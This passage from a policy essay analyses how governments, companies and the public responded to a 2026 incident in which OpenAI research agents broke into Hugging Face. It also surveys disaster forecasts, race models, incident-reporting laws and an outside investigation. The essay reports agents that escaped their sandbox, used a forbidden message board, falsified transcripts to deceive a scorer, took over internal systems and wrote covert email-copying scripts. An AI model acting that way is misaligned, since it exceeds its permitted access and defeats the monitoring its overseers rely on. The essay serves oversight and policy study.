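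In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would expand incident reporting, let states keep stricter laws and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

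State officials put pressure on OpenAI without a new law. On 3 August, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote that the company had "unleashed" an experimental AI without reasonable controls. Their complaint was about carelessness rather than AI escaping human control.

Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, also focused mainly on liability, arguing that a company whose AI causes damage should pay for it. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. The law professor Paul Ohm told senators that criminal laws usually require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an autonomous agent. He urged them to consider strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage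 to critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay even if nobody proved it was at fault.

The day before the hearing, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

### The White House accord

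President Trump at first rejected new guardrails. On 14 September he blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for public concern about AI and wrote that only China was happy about it, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.

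The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. They also agreed to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents of that kind. This clause is therefore probably a direct result of the summer's events.

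Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. It also sets no common testing method and names no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

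The government was moving towards some oversight before the incident. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine the most advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the accord as a turn towards lighter regulation, because it relies on companies to police themselves. The incidents seem to have changed what the administration asked companies to do, without making it more willing to force them.

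### What the companies did themselves

OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks and then released it to a limited group of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In mid-September, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company added safeguards. Dario Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic in an essay on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

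That essay was a sequel to one he had published on 12 September, which called on the industry to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. His plan had three parts:

- Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it permanently, with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
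- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first part on its own, promising the evaluators desks, access badges and laptops, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The second part may need government waivers, because an agreement among competitors to slow down could break antitrust law.

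Embedded evaluators could make a difference, because in July nobody outside OpenAI could have seen the agents' message board. But a company that invites evaluators can presumably also ask them to leave. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

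In a policy from April 2025, OpenAI said that if a model reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, the company would halt further development until it had suitable safeguards. Only OpenAI could decide whether this rule applied. Platformer wrote in *A big week for AI denialism* that the Hugging Face attack seemed to meet the definition of "critical". OpenAI told another outlet that it was conducting a thorough review.

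### The break-out, the resignation and automated research

A researcher's resignation also contributed to this activity. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Within a week, his posts had more than 170 million views. AI researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

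Some employees also worried that AI may soon do most of the work of AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter, gives this as its reason for asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress, in case they are needed. The letter doesn't mention Hugging Face. It also doesn't call for an immediate slowdown, though many people read it that way.

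The count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also suggests that the break-out was not the main reason people signed. By 28 July, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, and 1.9% at Google. But the incident influenced how executives talked about a slowdown. On the same day, Altman connected the break-out with the possible need to slow down, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

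The September events are harder to separate from the incident because the people involved were also reacting to it. Coxon called it a "warning shot" that might make American companies more willing to sign agreements on pacing, according to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned, but the two reasons he gave were the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its successors, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

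The resignation can't have caused the Kill Switch bill or the August letters, which came before it, and the Senate hearing was mostly about the attack. The resignation probably did more to prompt the most drastic proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety limits, and permanently ban AI systems that surpass human intelligence. Neither the attack nor the resignation shaped the FRONTIER Act's basic design.

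### What the polls can show

Public opinion of AI was probably getting worse before July. Nearly four in ten Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to a Bentley University and Gallup survey in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The results came out on 29 July, so most of the interviews probably took place before OpenAI's disclosure.

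Reuters and Ipsos asked a similar question more often. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society in September, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and the August poll had about as many, so a difference of up to about four points could easily be chance. Both polls also came after the break-out, so they can't show its effect.

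By the autumn, slowing AI development had clear public support. In the September poll, 55% said it would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. In another survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many wanted protecting workers to be a high priority. In November's elections, which gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, more than half of voters told NBC that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Some of them were surely thinking about their jobs or noise from a nearby data centre rather than escaping agents.

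### The same incident, opposite lessons

The attack on Hugging Face gave some people an argument for spreading powerful AI more widely. Hugging Face couldn't use the leading American models to defend itself, because the Trump administration had made companies limit those models' hacking abilities, so it used Chinese open models instead. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia had launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, and OpenAI and Google had signed a letter supporting open models. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender".

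This is a fair point about defence, but attackers would get the same models. Platformer notes that a company can suspend the account of someone who misuses a model it hosts, but can't recall an open model.

Reason also argues that Congress was overreacting to a single event. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the agents did what they were told and found security flaws along the way. He fears that a mandatory kill switch would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's minimum and stop trying to do better.

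Others dismissed the whole story as marketing, which is hard to believe because OpenAI's agents hacked one of its partners and the company took days to notice. Platformer also describes investors who complained that talk of a slowdown was the leading companies' attempt to capture regulators.

In Washington, the most influential objection to slowing AI development was that China wouldn't slow down. The Republican senator Joni Ernst made this argument at the September hearing, and the Democrat Gary Peters described policymakers as "between a rock and a hard place". Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate freely. Amodei shares some of the worry about China, and wants to keep advanced chips from it so that the United States doesn't lose its lead in a slowdown.

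Voters' views on racing to develop AI depend on how the question is asked. Most think the United States must develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). But when Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose between safe development and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73% said safe development was more important and 23% chose staying ahead.

### Does a warning slow a race?

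Some numbers show how the race model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* works. For two competing players, let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, π the probability that the system is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and S the share of the prize that goes to the loser. The payoffs from leading and following are

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

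F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, cancels when the two are set equal, so a player will race once the prize exceeds

V = I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when the prize exceeds

V = [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [(1 − S)π]

Suppose the winner takes the whole prize, deploying costs $10 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $200 billion. Each player will race for any prize above $12.5 billion, although deploying is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds $62.5 billion. The gap between these figures is the paper's "suicide region". If a warning shot convinces both players that a catastrophe would cost $400 billion, they will still race for any prize above $12.5 billion, but the prize needed to justify the risk rises to $112.5 billion, which doubles the gap.

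Changing the payoffs works better. A $100 billion penalty for deploying an unsafe system would raise the racing threshold from $12.5 billion to $37.5 billion, and guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would raise it to $62.5 billion.

The paper treats a warning as news about how bad a catastrophe would be. The Hugging Face attack was more informative about how likely one is, because it showed that a leading company had less control over its agents than it thought. In the model, that lowers π. If both players cut their estimate of π from 80% to 50%, the racing threshold rises from $12.5 billion to $20 billion, because the winner is less likely to enjoy the prize. So even under the paper's equations, a warning of this kind could slow the race slightly, but it would have the opposite effect on a company that concluded only its rivals were unsafe.

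Some of what happened in 2026 fits the model well. The employees' letter describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Amodei asked for help with coordination. The White House accord includes no penalties or prize-sharing, so according to the model it shouldn't reduce that pressure much. Its auditors might still be useful, because a regulator has to be able to detect unsafe deployment to penalise it. Hawley's proposal to make companies pay for damage is closer to what the paper recommends.

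But OpenAI paused training before it had any binding agreement with its competitors. The model doesn't really allow for this, because it assumes a single irreversible deployment after which the loser gets almost nothing. In 2026, several companies were selling competing AI systems, and one that released a system two weeks late could still find customers. The assumption may become more realistic as companies get closer to AI that can improve itself. If it does, they would find it harder to pause when pausing mattered most.

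The paper also describes a more hopeful earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In that model, players choose before the race begins whether to cooperate, and mutual restraint is stable if they would lose more from a catastrophe than they could gain by moving first. A frightening enough warning could then help. Which model is more realistic depends on whether governments and companies can still reach an agreement, and the events of 2026 don't settle that.

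### Why people noticed this one

Part of the explanation is that a leading AI company told people the attack mattered. Anthropic had disclosed Mythos Preview's escape in a 244-page technical document that few officials would read. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* also suggests that the attack made a good story because it sounded like science fiction coming true.

Autonomy is another possible reason. In the Chinese spying campaign of 2025, people still directed Claude, but nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

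None of these explanations is enough by itself. Anthropic confirmed the spying campaign, and the ransomware attacker that Sysdig described was fully automated, but neither case had a lasting effect. The OpenAI incident was a good story about an autonomous attack, and a well-known company confirmed it. Its named victim had already reported the break-in publicly, and other companies soon disclosed similar cases, which made the incident harder to call a freak accident. Because only one incident had all these features, nobody can tell which of them mattered most.

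### Premises 1 and 2

Part of the response fits premise 2, that sceptics can dismiss an event without deaths as a fixable fault. Thierer viewed the agents as following instructions, and the accord leaves companies to fix their own problems. But the attorneys general and Hawley, like Klonick, treated the attack as a company's failure and wanted OpenAI held accountable.

Premise 1 is too strong if "change policy" includes hearings, official demands and voluntary commitments, since governments did all of these without a single death. It is too early to judge the premise for binding law. The six rules that followed the earlier disasters and discoveries took eight to 28 months, which here would mean March 2027 to November 2028. If Congress has passed nothing by then, despite public support and bills that were ready within days, premise 1 will look much more plausible than it does now.

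## How likely a clear case is

Congress may yet act on the Hugging Face attack, but many people are still waiting for a clearer case. Their chance of getting one depends on how often AI does serious harm and how often people then agree about what happened. Most published forecasts cover only the harm.

### Forecasts of disaster by 2030

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Tetlock study mentioned earlier, contains an unusually thorough set of forecasts. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction. The groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting, and their median answers were far apart.

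| Event by 2030 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days | 17% | 3% |
| "Escalating warning shots", after about ten minutes' thought | 9% | 0.2% |
| The same, after about an hour's thought | 5% | 0.25% |
| A developer tries to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million because it sought power | 30% | 5% |

"Escalating warning shots" meant two disasters. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion in damage within three days. The second, within three years of the first, had to kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion in damage. A terrorist's bioweapon would count if it depended on advanced AI, but drone warfare in Ukraine would not. More than 80% of a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, would have to agree that recent AI had made the difference. This condition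 tests whether the disasters can be attributed to AI, but these researchers are not the people who most need persuading.

No known AI disaster since then has come close to those death tolls. But the last event in the table seems to have happened in July 2026, when OpenAI withdrew the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. Autonomous hacking counted as power-seeking under the question's terms, and a model of that kind almost certainly cost more than $10 million. The sceptics had thought such an event unlikely, but said it would raise their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe only from about 0.1% to 0.2%.

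Mass deaths would apparently persuade the sceptics more than a harmless test result. After an hour's thought, they said that escalating disasters would raise their estimate to 1.3%, slightly above the 1% they gave for a finding that AI could replicate and avoid shutdown. The essay *What Convincing Warning Shot Could Help Prevent Extinction* gives their estimate after such disasters as 0.25%, which would make the disasters less persuasive than the test finding, but in the study's hour-long forecasts 0.25% is the chance the sceptics gave of the disasters happening.

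The worried group started with a 28% estimate of existential catastrophe. After ten minutes, they said the disasters would raise it to 37%, but after an hour they said the disasters would lower it to 17%. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some of the group presumably expected the disasters to frighten governments into acting.

### Losing rights without losing lives

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked about "administrative disempowerment", in which AI systems shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life. For example, AI might prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or limit internet access for more than 10% of its people for three months. In July 2023, eight superforecasters gave this an average chance of 16% by 2030. Five experts gave it 37%. In December 2025, a handful of traders betting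 play money on the forecasting site Manifold put it at 34% (*Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*).

Both groups in the study found this question the most informative of those about 2030. On average, the superforecasters said such an event would multiply their estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 13. But that average depends heavily on one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance of happening and would raise their estimate a hundredfold if it did. The break-outs of 2026 were far below the study's thresholds.

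This kind of event could be a clear case without any deaths, which would make it a counterexample to premise 2. It could also be unclear, because if a government used AI to decide who could vote, many people would blame the government rather than the AI.

### Current questions about AI-caused deaths

Forecasts with lower thresholds give much higher probabilities:

- Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. They answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack.
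- Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In 2025 its 135 forecasters gave this a 75% chance.
- Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* uses a similar threshold. In July 2025 traders put the chance at 34% by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030.
- Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* asks whether an official body or major news organisation will credibly blame AI for that many deaths by the end of 2035. The answer was 70%, but only about three people had traded.

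The summer's break-outs killed nobody, so they don't meet any of these death-toll thresholds. The Minab strike killed more than 100 people, but nobody has established that AI caused it. An event can be deadly enough to meet a forecast's threshold while people still disagree about whether it qualifies. A billion-dollar software failure could meet the financial thresholds but provide little evidence about catastrophic risk.

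### Would a warning change anything?

Around 2022, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated a 12% chance that a warning shot would ever happen. He had in mind a sudden event that people widely blame on AI and that is at least a tenth as shocking and deadly as the September 11 attacks, which implies a threshold of about 300 deaths.

Bensinger then imagined a warning shot in 2023, in a world where human-level AI would arrive in 2050 and had only a 1% chance of turning out well. He thought the warning was 85% likely to have no major effect, 12% likely to make the situation a lot worse and 3% likely to make it a lot better. If those proportions held for any warning shot, the chance of getting one that made things a lot better would be about 0.4%. He stressed that his numbers were very unreliable and that his colleagues would give quite different ones.

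One researcher in the 2020 exchange about strong and weak warning shots had been far more confident that some would occur. Assuming nobody had solved the problem by the time AI was capable of each act, this researcher put the chance at 90% for offences such as embezzlement, 60% for major damage such as blowing up a building, and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world. The Hugging Face attack arguably belongs in the first category, since breaking into a company's computers is a crime.

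It was not deadly enough to meet Bensinger's definition, but it still offers some evidence of how people react. Sentinel, a forecasting group, recorded letters from House Democrats asking OpenAI and Anthropic to explain their models' break-ins. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a 2026 essay, treats the interest from companies and officials as a reason for more optimism, though its author still expects that developers won't stop a rogue superintelligence in time. Bensinger could fairly reply that hearings and voluntary promises are not a major effect. His view that a large effect would probably be harmful looks weaker, because most of the official response so far has favoured more oversight.

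Even the attack's effect on AI companies is hard to judge. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* gave an 18% chance that one event would make at least two of six named organisations turn sharply towards alignment work. OpenAI called the attack a warning shot and paused training, so it may count as one of the two. Anthropic made larger promises, but it isn't on the list. Google and Meta are on the list and signed the White House accord, but people could reasonably deny that signing it was a sharp turn.

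On Metaculus, 23 forecasters gave a 75% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than 1 million people before 2050 (*If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people*, 2024).

### Multiplying the conditions

None of these forecasts gives the probability of a clear case, but a simple calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose a serious AI event becomes a clear case only if it meets five conditions:

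1. People outside the organisation responsible learn about it.
2. Records survive that show what the AI did.
3. Investigators get those records and publish what they find.
4. Sceptics accept that AI caused the event.
5. Sceptics also agree on which danger it shows.

Give each condition a probability of 0.6, assuming that the event has met all the earlier ones. The chance of meeting all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If ten such events happen and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is a clear case is

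1 − (1 − 0.6⁵)¹⁰ ≈ 55%

The 0.6 is purely illustrative, and the answer is very sensitive to it.

| Probability of each condition | Chance that one event is a clear case | Chance of at least one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 98% |

We should expect a clear case if each condition's probability is slightly above 0.6 but not if it is slightly below, and nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a tenth. The Hugging Face attack met the first four conditions and failed the fifth. If each probability is 0.6, about one event in 20 should do the same, but a single event can't show whether 0.6 is too high or too low.

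The chance of a clear case also depends on the number of candidates, which varies with what people count. If they counted every serious cyberattack, the list could soon reach hundreds. But most of those attacks would have almost no chance of becoming a clear case, so adding them wouldn't raise the overall chance much.

### Linked events and a deadline

Meeting one condition probably makes the next easier to meet. Good records help investigators, and a good investigation helps to persuade sceptics. If an event had a 60% chance of becoming public and, once public, a 90% chance of meeting each of the four later conditions, it would be a clear case 39% of the time. Someone who multiplies five separate guesses without allowing for these links can therefore make a clear case look much rarer than it is.

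Links between events usually lower the chance of getting at least one clear case. Events are linked because the same companies hold the records and the same sceptics judge the results. Suppose there is an even chance that sceptics will never agree on what any AI event shows. To keep the average at 8%, each event must then have about a 16% chance of being a clear case if sceptics are open to persuasion. The chance of at least one clear case in ten events falls from 55% to 41%. If the events were so closely linked that either all ten or none would be clear cases, it would be only 8%. Rosenberg and colleagues presumed that the events they asked about were linked, but they didn't measure how strongly.

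The point of no return also limits how many events can count. At two candidates a year, it takes five years to get ten. If the point of no return is only one year away, there are two candidates and a 15% chance of a clear case.

Investigations use up some of that time. If it takes two years to establish what happened, only events in the first three of the five years can produce a warning in time, and the chance falls to 38%. With a deadline 18 months away, it falls to zero. The delay matters most for biological attacks, because their causes can take many years to establish. By contrast, OpenAI's agents left such full records that outsiders could publish a detailed account within about six weeks of the company's disclosure.

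### How many deaths a clear case might cost

The calculation so far doesn't include how much harm an event does. In many kinds of disaster, a few events account for much of the total deaths, and a power law is a simple way to describe this. Under a power law with tail exponent α, the share of events that kill at least x people is proportional to x^−α. If α is 1, events with at least ten times as many deaths are a tenth as common, so we should expect about 100 events with at least 10 deaths for each event with at least 1,000.

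| Tail exponent | Events with at least 10 deaths for each with at least 1,000 | Total deaths in the events below 1,000 | Chance that an event with at least 1,000 deaths kills at least 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | About 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 100 | About 4,600 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | About 27,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose sceptics accept only events that kill at least 1,000 people as clear cases. With an exponent of 1, there would be about 99 smaller deadly events for each one they accept, and those smaller events would kill about 4,600 people in total. The accepted event would have an even chance of killing more than 2,000. A higher exponent means many more small disasters beforehand, which gives people plenty of time to get used to them. A lower exponent means fewer small disasters, but makes the first clear case more likely to be enormous.

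If whether an event is a clear case depends more on the evidence than on the death toll, a clear case is likely to kill far fewer people. Suppose every event with at least 10 deaths has the same 8% chance of being a clear case. We should then expect a clear case after about 13 such events, and with an exponent of 1, it has a 90% chance of killing fewer than 100 people. So the claim that a clear case would be very deadly depends mostly on premise 2, that sceptics dismiss events without many deaths.

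Nobody knows the exponent for AI harm, and the value of 1 is only an assumption. To estimate it, researchers would need many deadly events that people agree AI caused, and so far there are hardly any. Even ten would leave a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 1.6. With an exponent of 0.4, there would be about six events with at least 10 deaths for each with at least 1,000, and with an exponent of 1.6 there would be about 1,600.

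More data might not settle it either, because AI keeps changing. Accidents with weak systems may be a poor guide to accidents with more capable ones, and harm from self-spreading viruses could have a very different exponent from harm from software faults in hospitals. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* gave a 35% chance of an AI event by 2027 with more than 100 deaths or $100 million in damage, and 5% for one a thousand times larger. That implies an exponent of about 0.3, so the largest disasters would be surprisingly common compared with small ones. But only three people had traded, and the question mixes deaths with dollars.

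### The probabilities are not fixed

People can change the probabilities that these calculations treat as fixed. Whether records survive depends partly on how long AI companies must keep them. Whether investigators can publish depends on who controls the evidence. OpenAI let outsiders examine its records, while the Pentagon has not released its Minab report. *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”*, an interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a plan to track signs of loss of control and report them to policymakers, which could make the first condition more likely.

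In the example with ten events, raising the chance that records survive from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the chance of a clear case from 55% to 71%. If investigators also had a 0.9 chance of getting the records and publishing their findings, the chance of a clear case would be 85%. A forecast that assumes today's rules could therefore be wrong if it leads someone to change those rules. The probabilities could also fall, for example if companies became more secretive or AI agents learned to falsify their logs.

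Better investigation may do less to help meet the fifth condition, that sceptics agree on the danger. After the Hugging Face attack, people had detailed evidence and still disagreed about which danger it showed. If the chance of sceptics agreeing were only 10%, each event would have about a 7% chance of being a clear case, even if each of the other four conditions had a 90% chance of being met.

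## Getting clear evidence without deaths

One reply to the argument that clear cases will be rare and deadly is that people can get clear evidence from incidents that kill nobody. If companies had to report dangerous incidents and let outsiders investigate them, a break-out that hurt nobody might persuade people as well as a disaster would. The reporting laws did badly in an early test of this idea in the summer of 2026.

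### What companies have to report

Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), developers of the most powerful models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

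1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

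Only the deception category can apply before serious harm has happened, and it may not cover the Hugging Face attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack. The catastrophic risk condition is the hardest to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. New York and Illinois define reportable incidents the same way.

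Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before outsiders knew that some agents had falsified their own transcripts. The falsification strengthens the case that the agents used deception to get round monitoring, although they meant to deceive an automated scorer. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The exclusion therefore doesn't cover OpenAI's evaluation, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives it as another reason why the law didn't apply.

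The catastrophic-risk condition is also circular, because a company has to decide what an incident shows before it files the report that would help others decide. Even then, the report has to include little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. The public can't request it under the state's records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries.

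The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, asks for much more. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A breach counts even if it injures nobody, and the examples include cyberattacks and self-exfiltration. The company must later explain the root cause, including which safeguards failed. But the reports go to the EU's AI Office, not the public. The Commission also couldn't enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That was 12 days after OpenAI disclosed its role.

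The table gives likely readings of the two texts, not official rulings.

| Case | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Disputed, and only as deception of the developer | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Claude models' break-ins during Anthropic's tests | Probably not, since they injured nobody | Yes, if the breaches were serious enough |
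| Mythos 5's attempt to slip malicious code into a public project | Probably not, since it deceived a stranger and not its developer | Probably not, since the attempt failed |
| Breach of nine Mexican agencies | Probably not, since a person directed it and it injured nobody | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Minab school strike | Probably not, since nobody has shown a loss of control | Probably not, since the AI Act excludes military systems |

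So Mythos 5's attempt to deceive a software maintainer, one of the summer's most revealing incidents, might not be reportable under either text. The EU code mentions near misses, but a near miss alone doesn't trigger a serious-incident report.

California may soon widen its law. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the resulting proposals would cover events like the Hugging Face attack. They would shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

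A shorter deadline would help less than it seems to, because it is counted from when a company discovers the incident. OpenAI's agents began using a forbidden message board in May, but the company did not understand what they were doing until July. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's abilities.

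### What counts as loss of control

A law on loss-of-control incidents also needs to define "loss of control", and SB 53 uses the phrase without defining it. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what it means. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel offered a definition in September 2026 that covers situations in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

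The Hugging Face attack is a borderline case under the panel's definition. OpenAI failed to stop the agents for days, but mainly because it didn't know what they were doing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell considers the episode a significant loss of control, while Heidy Khlaaf rejects the phrase "loss of control" altogether. The attack would fall under SB 53's loss-of-control category only if it had injured or killed somebody.

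OpenAI disclosed a much smaller incident on 18 November. One of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. This may well count as loss of control if the term means that a system departs from its intended rules, but not if it means that people can't stop the system.

A broader definition of a warning shot catches more real dangers but also produces more false alarms. Suppose AI companies see 1,000 odd incidents in a year, and ten of them reveal a serious danger. A broad definition might catch nine of the ten along with a fifth of the harmless incidents, so only 9 of the 207 reports, about 4%, would matter. A narrow definition might produce just four reports, two of them important, and miss the other eight dangers.

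One way around this is to ask for short reports on many incidents and investigate only a few in depth. Arnold and Llerena similarly recommend keeping narrow definitions for the more burdensome disclosures, while requiring basic reports of anything unexpected that reveals dangerous abilities or a security failure.

### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research is the best example so far of an in-depth investigation. OpenAI voluntarily invited the investigators to its offices, where they spent two days between 29 and 31 July. It gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300.

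The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, was a stage of some project. They didn't learn until the third visit that it was an agent's name, and that it usually meant the agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to the others.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and their later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions also left out some of the main things a sceptic would want to know: how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work.

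Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Readers have to trust them on this. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version.

The investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. Sol made some serious mistakes. One copy overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious code submission without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they couldn't rule it out.

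They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters. Newsom's experts suggest the state could assign auditors to companies, so that auditors wouldn't depend on the companies for work.

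### Comparison with air accidents

American air accident investigators don't need an invitation. The National Transportation Safety Board has a legal duty to investigate.

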